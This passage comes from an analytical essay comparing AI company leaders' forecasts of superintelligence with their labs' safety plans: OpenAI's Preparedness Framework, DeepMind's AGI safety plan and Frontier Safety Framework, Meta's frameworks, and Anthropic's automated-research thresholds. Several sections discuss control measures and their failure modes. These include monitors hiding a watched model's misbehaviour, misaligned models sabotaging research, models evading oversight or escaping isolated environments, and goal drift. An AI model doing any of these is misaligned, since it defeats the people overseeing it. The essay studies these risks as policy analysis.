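Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received even that. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed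 that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer answer, Altman and Brockman defended the company's record, arguing that no proven playbook exists for the path to AGI and that experience with real systems would have to guide them.

Leike was a party to the dispute and Fortune's sources were anonymous, but they agreed about the shortage of computing power, and Altman's reply did not contest it. OpenAI thus failed an early test of whether it would keep to a safety plan when the plan became expensive, even though no outside rule or rival forced it to depart from the plan.

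The 2023 announcement contained most of what Altman's essay lacked two years later:

| | Superalignment, July 2023 | "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to superintelligence | "Seems far off", but possible this decade | "Close" |
| Method for alignment | Build an automated alignment researcher | None named |
| Deadline | July 2027 | None |
| Resources | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 | None named |
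| Proof of success | Evidence that convinces machine learning and safety researchers | None named |
| If the work falls short | Share the findings so that others can plan | Not discussed |

Nobody has since reported a solution to alignment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how fast to go, and quoted the belief that no laboratory had solved it.

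### Learning from each release

By early 2025 OpenAI had settled on a different approach, which it described in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to imagine AGI as a leap from toy systems to one that changes the world. On that view, developers would have no chance to practise, so they should treat weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI gave this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, so a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

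Iterative deployment is the best support OpenAI has for the word "gentle". Many small releases give schools, employers and governments time to adjust, and they uncover problems that laboratory tests miss. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff used a model built for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the experience as further support for iterative deployment. But this was limited use inside the company, which could and did cut off access, so it is stronger evidence for small-scale trials than for public release.

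Learning from how people use a model also takes time, and the progress Altman forecasts would leave less of it. Suppose OpenAI needs six months to understand how a model behaves in use. If AI makes research ten times as fast, models will advance in those six months by what would now take five years, and the lessons may come from a system that only loosely resembles its successor. OpenAI warned that findings from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Altman also pointed out in his essay that a small misalignment does great harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on a product. Among 500 million users, a fault that hurts one in 10,000 would hurt 50,000 people before anyone could learn from it.

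OpenAI anticipated that some models might be too dangerous to release in the usual way. It might confine them to a controlled setting, give access only to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the AI develops. Under the last option, a superintelligence could design medicines without any customer talking to it. This is a sensible precaution, but nearly the opposite of making superintelligence cheap and available to all.

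In the post, OpenAI also said it expected the world after AGI to be "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s", with the transformation starting within a few years. Three months later Altman gave a much more soothing forecast, writing that the 2030s might not be wildly different "in the most important ways", since people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Both forecasts can be true, because people in the 1500s did these things too, but a change as large as that of the past five centuries would not be gentle in any ordinary sense.

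Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the post. He argued that the post subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's text does not set the bar that high, since it recommends acting before risks fully materialise. But Brundage was right that the approach favours release, because a company that counts every release as a contribution to safety always has a safety reason to release, and needs a specific finding before it has a reason to wait. Mowshowitz was kinder in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calling the document strong given its assumptions and criticising the assumptions instead.

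### What the Preparedness Framework requires

A company that releases models gradually needs a rule for when to hold one back, and OpenAI's is in its Preparedness Framework. The company published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025.

Under version 2, OpenAI formally tracks a dangerous ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm. Testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The two thresholds, High and Critical, mean different things in each area:

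- In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.
- In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

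OpenAI measures these abilities in two stages. The first uses automated tests with pass marks that the company sets beforehand. These tests need few enough resources to run on every important model. If the results leave doubt, specialists investigate in more depth, for instance with laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it did not meet the criteria and that society as a whole would have to deal with most of the problem. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and pointed to the first version's Critical level for persuasion, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Such an AI could surely cause severe harm, so the omission is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI had a better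 case that current models were far from that level, but that supports setting a high threshold rather than removing it.

The framework bears on Altman's first step mainly through its rules on misaligned models. OpenAI requires a separate report on misalignment if a model reaches High in any area and can also carry out a long attack without human direction. In the report, the company may argue that the model has adopted human values, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm. The company may also argue that the model can't act alone, that people and other AI systems watch it closely enough to stop it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. Only the first two arguments depend on the model being aligned. The others are reasons an unaligned model would do no harm, so OpenAI can release powerful systems under the framework while the alignment problem remains unsolved.

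That is reasonable for a tool that people can watch and switch off. It becomes less reasonable as models grow more capable, because each of the other arguments assumes some limit on what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, judged the new version clearly better than the old one, which had a single sentence on alignment. But it called the new version "totally inadequate" on misalignment and complained that OpenAI did not say how sure it has to be that a safeguard works. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient.

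### The clause about competitors

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the summary that accompanied version 2, that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The framework itself sets more conditions. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first conclude that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's.

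The last condition is stricter than the exception in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which did not require the company to remain more careful than the rival. But it still ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer in the field. On a hypothetical ten-point scale of caution, a company at eight could drop to three if a rival at two released a dangerous model.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that safeguards achieve little once the danger is available elsewhere. This argument works fairly well for misuse. A terrorist who can get weapon designs from one chatbot gains little from a second, so a second company protects few people by refusing him. The argument doesn't carry over to misalignment. If a rival has built a system that might escape human control, a second such system at OpenAI adds a separate danger. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards in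 that case, but the company did not limit the clause to misuse, and its own leadership assesses the risk.

### "Potentially catastrophic" in November 2025

Five months after Altman's essay, OpenAI partly addressed what he had left out. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, it wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy such systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". This makes Altman's first step an explicit condition for his second. OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field might slow development as systems approached the ability to improve themselves, and hoped that alignment research would inform that decision.

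If alignment is not solved in time, the natural response is to slow down. OpenAI did not say what finding would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or whether it would slow down if others refused. Its view that progress is gradual also makes any condition for slowing down harder to apply. If AGI is only a point in a series of models, and superintelligence a later one, a company needs some measure for identifying the model it must not release. The November statement did not include one.

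OpenAI was also more specific about the pace, and somewhat more cautious. Altman had expected systems with novel insights in 2026, while the company now expected "very small discoveries" that year and more significant ones from 2028. It agreed with him about everyday life, which it thought would feel "surprisingly constant" because people's habits change slowly. As evidence, it cited the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Daily life went on much as before after computers passed the popular version of the test, which had seemed a distant milestone for decades.

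### A framework still waiting for its update

The forecast about discoveries has held up well in cybersecurity. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These are the company's own figures, but it sent 304 of its critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, who can check them.

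OpenAI did not update the framework fast enough to keep up with this progress. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, which according to Constantin dated mostly from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, still citing the April 2025 version. It released the model on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) called significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version of the framework in its entries from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and the company was still using the Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber.

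OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the framework, so it broke no firm promise. It also strengthened Astra's safeguards without waiting for the new text. But the general rules for Critical models were supposed to come before the first such model, and OpenAI instead worked out Astra's safeguards when the model already existed. This is the clearest case of OpenAI's safety planning lagging behind its own 2025 forecast that such systems would come soon.

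On 28 May 2026 OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, so the laws led OpenAI to return to part of the subject it had set aside when it dropped persuasion.

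### Mowshowitz's objections and a sympathetic reading

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views and then disputed them passage by passage. When Altman remarked that the world was less strange than one might expect so close to superintelligence, Mowshowitz answered that being close to building it changes little and that the strangeness will come once it exists. He was equally unimpressed by Altman's promise that people would still have families and lakes in the 2030s, because people had both in 1000 BCE and the promise therefore amounts to saying that people will be alive.

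Mowshowitz objected mainly to Altman's argument that people will adapt to AI because they found new jobs when machines took their old ones. Those machines were tools, and people remained the most capable agents. If AI can do every new job too, that history gives no reason to expect that people will find work. Mowshowitz gave the example of chess, where people once beat computers, then computers beat people, and for a short time a person working with a computer beat either alone. After that, the person added nothing. He also argued that people cannot adapt to a disaster that kills them.

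Altman partly answered this by arguing that people are hard-wired to care about other people and much less about machines. People still prefer to watch each other play chess, which supports his point, but very few players make a living from it. His argument also does not address the danger of losing control, and Mowshowitz is right that the essay offers nothing on that beyond the instruction to solve alignment.

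He also called the two-step plan contradictory, arguing that AI systems that pursue what everyone collectively wants can't also give each user a lot of freedom. This goes too far, because a society can collectively want its members to be free within limits, and Altman did mention "broad bounds" that society would have to set. But the objection is still partly right, because the plan then depends entirely on those bounds and Altman didn't propose any.

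Other critics treated Altman less fairly. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarised the essay as a claim that AI is all upside. Altman had written that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that safety was a serious challenge, though he discussed both only briefly.

The pro-growth, pro-technology newsletter *Faster, Please* was more sympathetic. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* described the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade, written partly to counter public fear of AI. The article was inclined to accept the "gentle" part because important inventions have usually taken a long time to spread from the laboratory to the wider economy. It doubted the dates because it saw no sign of such rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

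That is a good reason to expect a gentle transition, but only a slow one, in which businesses and governments have decades to adjust. Altman wanted a gentle transition that also brought abundant intelligence in the 2030s and robots that build robots, and the history of earlier inventions can't support both. The argument is also about how quickly customers adopt a technology, but a model that its developer cannot control is dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone has adopted it.

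Altman revised the second step of his path in November 2026, when he and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. Being able to monitor a model falls far short of guaranteeing that it has the right goals, but this condition would give developers a reason to stop, which nothing in the 2025 essay does.

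## Google DeepMind and Meta: their leaders' forecasts and their safety plans

Altman named alignment as a first step but gave no method for it. Two months before his essay, safety researchers at Google DeepMind had published a safety plan with methods chosen to suit their forecast of how soon and how fast AI might advance. Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 contained an equally bold forecast and two sentences on safety.

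### Hassabis's forecasts and his warnings

Hassabis expects AI to bring a change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". He told The Guardian this in the summer of 2025, according to Crouse (2025) in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’*. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would mean a hundred times as much change each year. These figures are only a rough comparison, because nobody has a unit for the size of an industrial revolution, but they sound far bolder than Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology.

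PC Gamer reported that in 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035. By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and he thought it might arrive gradually. He said on the 20VC podcast that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He said this fitted his co-founder Shane Legg's 2010 prediction that AGI would take 20 years. He thinks several major advances are still missing, including continuous learning, long-term planning and greater consistency.

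Hassabis usually adds a warning to his forecasts. In his 2025 interview, he conceded that the gains of the Industrial Revolution were far from equally shared. In February 2026 he promised "radical abundance", but only after a turbulent transition of about a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026). That June he told an audience at Stanford that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation that could keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). These warnings are about upheaval, inequality and competition, while his researchers dealt with the danger from AI systems themselves.

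### A forecast as the starting point of a safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan. Legg is one of its thirty authors. The plan addresses a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

For ordinary risks, Shah and colleagues accept learning from each release, an approach like OpenAI's. They reject it for severe harm, meaning an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity, because developers can't wait for such an incident to learn from it. Developers have to prepare before the evidence exists, so they need explicit assumptions about what is coming.

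Shah and colleagues assume it is plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, the early end of Hassabis's range, but they put limited trust in any forecast. They cite a review of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from laypeople's. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming human workers at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047.

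Because the date could be so near, they want an "anytime" approach, with safety measures that a company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. They therefore favour methods that fit into the way companies already train models, and leave aside slower research, such as formal methods, which might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. The proofs and numerical limits on risk that Tegmark demands might not be ready in time either.

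They also assume that progress may speed itself up, because AI systems that do research make AI more efficient, and more efficient AI does more research. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on what economists call the returns to research, written *r*. Under steady growth, each doubling of research effort eventually yields *r* doublings of efficiency. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

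The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for four other areas of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overestimates growth by ignoring the need for experiments and underestimates it by holding the number of chips fixed.

Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway loop is plausible. They also cite Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate that AI is more likely than not to bring a century of technological progress in a decade, which is close to the compressed progress that Amodei forecasts. They contrast that estimate with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add no more than 0.9 per cent to American output in ten years.

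If the loop does accelerate rapidly, people will have very little time to notice a problem and react. Under the plan, AI therefore takes on more of the safety work as its abilities grow, and eventually does "the vast majority" of the thinking involved. OpenAI's Superalignment team had made an automated alignment researcher its main goal, whereas Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up a programme that people can begin without it.

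The plan depends most heavily on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that AI systems' general ability will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. The assumption places no limit on how much ability can rise in a year. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one year, ten years' progress in that year would still count as smooth.

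If progress is continuous, the researchers can try their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. They can also prepare for the abilities they can foresee over the next few increases in scale, rather than for any conceivable machine. They can tolerate sudden improvements that are rare, confined to a narrow skill, and too small to take a model from useless at a task to reliable in a single step.

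The evidence for continuity is decent. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Owen found that overall scores on broad tests could be predicted to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Shah and colleagues also searched for models that had jumped from guessing to above 90 per cent on some task, and found only a few. One was GPT-3, on a set of mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in training.

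An error of 20 points matters a good deal, though, when a company needs to know whether its next model will cross a danger threshold. Shah and colleagues also warn that a leap in capability sometimes surprises researchers, who only afterwards find a measure that shows smooth progress. And outsiders may discover a way of using a released model that suddenly makes it much more capable, before anyone has tested it in that form.

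### The two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Their first defence is to train a model that doesn't try to cause such harm. This is difficult when the human judge has to score work they can't fully understand. In one proposed method, two copies of the model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to the judge, who may then be able to follow a subtle error they might have missed alone. Because a model can behave well in training and badly in new situations, developers also look for cases where it fails and train it on those.

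Their second defence is designed for cases where the first has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal. They restrict its access, record its activity and isolate it from sensitive systems. A monitor that costs little to run reads everything the model produces and passes anything suspicious to a more capable and more expensive one. Since these monitors are also AI systems, the defence fails if they hide the misbehaviour of the model they are watching.

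The two defences have different effects when progress is fast. An aligned model would do its best to align its successor, which could then do the same for the next, a process Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. A misaligned model under close guard may do no severe harm, but people could not rely on its research because they would struggle to check it for sabotage. The second defence could therefore keep a laboratory safe for a time without helping it to align more powerful models.

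### What fails if progress jumps

If a new model were far more capable than trends had led its developers to expect, they would lose the chance to practise on a slightly weaker one, and a false assumption in their methods could first show up in a system able to do severe harm. Shah and colleagues think people can oversee models moderately more capable than themselves, but they don't claim this for superintelligence. Restrictions on what the model can access would probably hold up best after such a jump, because a model with no connection to the power grid can't switch the grid off, however capable it is. But developers can design an isolated environment only against the escape methods they can imagine.

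A jump would also bring forward the dangers that the plan leaves for later. Shah and colleagues postpone work on new risks from superintelligence, on AI that edits its own weights, and on goal drift, in which a model that learns while in use changes what it is trying to do. They reasoned in 2025 that models were still weak at this kind of learning and that developers would see it coming. Hassabis, however, names continuous learning among the advances that AGI still needs. If he is right about both the advance and the date, goal drift could become a problem within the few years he expects AGI to take, even though the company's safety plan postpones work on it. That possibility makes the researchers' advice to keep watching for such learning urgent.

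Smooth progress can also be too fast for safety teams to keep up with. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. If a safety team needs three months to study the effects of each fourfold increase, it finishes nine months before the next one. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the next increase arrives in about five weeks. Even if ability rises exactly as predicted, the team then finishes its study eight weeks after the next increase has arrived.

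The plan is to use AI to speed up the safety team too. Shah and colleagues expect safety and capabilities research to accelerate at similar rates at first, because they share tasks such as writing experiments and building datasets. They admit that nobody knows whether this will last, and they leave for future work what to do if capabilities pull ahead. OpenAI has observed that safety is harder to measure than mathematical skill, which is a reason to expect capabilities to pull ahead. The plan therefore depends on a second forecast, about the speed of safety research, which has much less evidence behind it.

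### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind applies its plan against misuse through the Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0, which widened the range of risks. Version 3.1, from April 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. Version 3.1 also covers misalignment and, with separate thresholds, AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

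Google DeepMind's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company can foresee. Version 3.1 added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked level for misalignment if it is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company must then assess that danger periodically, including the danger from internal use.

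The testing procedure relies on the continuity assumption. Staff assess a new model before its first outside release, and later versions if they are substantially more capable. They also set an alert threshold to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up, they may test more often or move the threshold. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level protects the company only while ability rises in steps smaller than that gap.

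The company promises to review the framework at least once a year and has so far replaced it every seven to nine months. That may be too slow if research accelerates sharply. The company can review earlier if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, but it has not tied early reviews to any measured rate of progress.

Google DeepMind is also free to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what will suit models more advanced than today's. Shah and colleagues had argued that foresight would let a company build its defences in advance. The two texts don't contradict each other, since the company says it will apply some safeguards early where appropriate. But an outsider can't check whether a safeguard is on schedule before the company has said what it will be.

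For misuse risks, Google DeepMind must have deployment safeguards in place before it releases a model externally, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. For risks from misalignment and automated research, it also needs safeguards before risky internal use. It may count a release as less dangerous if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. In such a case, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the competitor, but Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk don't require this.

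The framework's one-paragraph section on governance leaves the decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable to an "appropriate governance function", and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new lower thresholds and the stronger security standard but called the governance section thin and criticised the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic in 2024 at least specified which two people would decide.

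### Zuckerberg's letter and the framework behind it

Zuckerberg based the forecast in Meta's July 2025 letter on one observation, that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He imagined an assistant for everyone, mostly in glasses that see and hear what their owner does. Rivals, he said, would instead automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts.

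In his two sentences on safety, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it made open source. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. Zuckerberg did not say which concerns he meant or what would make a model too dangerous to publish. In the next sentence, which begins with "Still", he returned to giving people as much power as possible.

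Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was in force when Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight, a forecast he based on machines improving themselves. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of human control over AI. Meta could defend the narrower scope by pointing out that weapons and hacking were the nearer dangers, but Zuckerberg's announcement weakened that defence.

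Meta closed this gap in its written policy about eight months later, when its Advanced AI Scaling Framework added loss of control. When it introduced its model Muse Spark, Meta said it had tested the model under the new rules, both before and after applying safeguards. The tests without safeguards show what someone who removed them could do with the model, and the tests with safeguards show what an ordinary user could do. The company also tested the model's alignment and its resistance to deliberate attacks.

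### Meta in August and September 2026

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years" and called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". The essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. In the same announcement, Meta released one model's weights and said it planned to release those of a version of Muse Spark within weeks.

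Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. A balance of power offers some protection if owners can control their systems, since a bank could use its superintelligence to improve its locks against a burglar who also had one. But it offers none if owners can't control them, and spreading such systems more widely would then add to the danger. Google DeepMind's researchers leave out nearly the opposite problem, since they set aside harms that arise between many people, organisations and AI systems as a matter for governance.

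In September, after Amodei proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown, Zuckerberg answered that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. As evidence, he cited Meta's Muse agent. Meta had delayed its release by several months to make it safer, without first asking other laboratories to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that customers would reject agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. He also supported the use of independent evaluators, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026).

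These incentives work best on faults that customers notice. A company whose agent books the wrong flight soon loses business, but one whose agent quietly plants a weakness in a customer's software may not, until somebody finds it. Liability is limited too, because a company can lose no more than it owns and a catastrophe could cost far more. The delay is better evidence, since Meta apparently gave up months of sales without waiting for its rivals. But it only shows that a company will postpone one product by itself, not that it would take the harder step of stopping development of a more capable model while rivals carried on.

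Zuckerberg also said Meta had committed "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is a sensible response to the danger of self-improvement, which he had treated as a promising sign in his 2025 letter. But the commitment covers only a share of Meta's computing power, and the total is growing. If a company keeps 20 per cent of its computing power for research while the total grows tenfold, its research gets ten times as much.

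### What a plan must contain before anyone can check it

An outsider can compare a safety plan with a forecast only if both describe the same future. The plan has to state which ability the company is preparing for and by when, how fast the company expects progress to be, what it is leaving for later, what would prove the plan wrong, and roughly how long the safety work will take.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta |
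|---|---|---|
| Ability and date | Top one per cent of skilled adults at most mental work, plausibly by 2030 | Superintelligence, "in the next few years" as of August 2026 |
| Expected pace | Possibly very fast, but without large jumps relative to the resources used | Self-improvement "slow for now" in July 2025 |
| Left for later | Goal drift, superintelligence, AI that edits its own weights | Loss of control until April 2026, without a stated plan to return to it in the letter |
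| Sign that the plan is wrong | Jumps in ability that are large, frequent or general | None in the letter |
| Time the safety work needs | No estimate | None in the letter |

Google DeepMind's plan is much easier to criticise than Zuckerberg's letter, which is to its credit. Readers can find the plan's weak point about continuous learning only because Shah and colleagues wrote down what they were postponing and why. Zuckerberg's letter uses words like "rigorous" and "careful", which are so vague that they fit almost any safety record.

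The lack of a time estimate is a serious gap even in the better plan. A company can apply an "anytime" measure at short notice, but the measure may still be too weak when the company needs it. Shah and colleagues give some idea of how far the work has got by listing the arguments a developer could use to show that a model is safe. The easiest is that the model is too weak to do severe harm, but they warned in April 2025 that this "may stop applying soon". The most convincing would be that researchers understand the model's internal workings well enough to certify it, but researchers were "currently far" from that. In between, a developer can argue that it would catch a misaligned model in time or that training gave the model the right goals, but both arguments still had open problems. Shah and colleagues set no date for solving these problems, although they thought the system that would need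 such arguments might be five years away.

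## Faster AI research as a promised benefit and as a danger threshold

Company leaders have promised that AI will speed up AI research, which would leave safety teams less time. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as using it to do AI research faster. He imagined "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which might yield better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware. He called the existing tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he did not claim that AI could already rewrite its own code unaided, and he mentioned no danger in that passage.

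Anthropic had treated the same prospect as a danger eight months earlier, in October 2024, when it set a capability threshold for automated AI research. It explained that such an ability could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, perhaps faster than the company could evaluate and address the risks. It thought the threshold might also give early warning of AI that can automate research in other fields. Amodei's forecast that most diseases would be defeated depends on AI of that kind.

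By 2026 the threshold covered more of the advances promised in the essays. Anthropic now applies it, in principle, to any field where very fast research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples. Altman's forecast for the 2030s relies on abundant energy and on robots that build robots. For now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because fast progress there could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

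### Two years of progress in one

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model reached the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, within one year.

It measured progress in effective compute and estimated three kinds of yearly growth for that period:

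- The computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold.
- Better algorithms had the same effect as a further 2.8-fold increase.
- Improvements made after training had the effect of another threefold increase.

Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Over two years, that compounds to 35 times 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. For progress to count as twice as fast, the effective compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow roughly a thousandfold within a year.

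That figure is uncertain because the threefold gain was an informal estimate. If the gain was twofold, effective compute grew about 24-fold a year, or about 550-fold over two years. Anthropic could also act on a projected acceleration without waiting for the year to end, which made the rule more useful as a warning but left more to judgement.

To avoid testing for the full threshold every time, Anthropic chose an easier ability as a checkpoint: completing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that failed could hardly automate AI research. By the time a model passed, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and it promised to specify in more detail which safeguards automated research would require.

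### How the threshold changed

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the automation of entry-level research work. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one.

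Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy took effect. It set the threshold at compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic released version 3.1, which defined the threshold as doubling the rate of improvement.

The choice matters because a laboratory can double each researcher's output without doubling its progress, for instance if experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic gave an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold overall gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still improves only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. A threshold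 of double the progress can therefore require research that is three times as productive.

By April Anthropic had also replaced its entry-level researcher threshold with a test of whether its models could substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. A model that could do the work of the junior staff but not the senior staff would have met the 2024 threshold but not this one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* identified a similar gap in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, objecting that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its April policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it had not added any by July.

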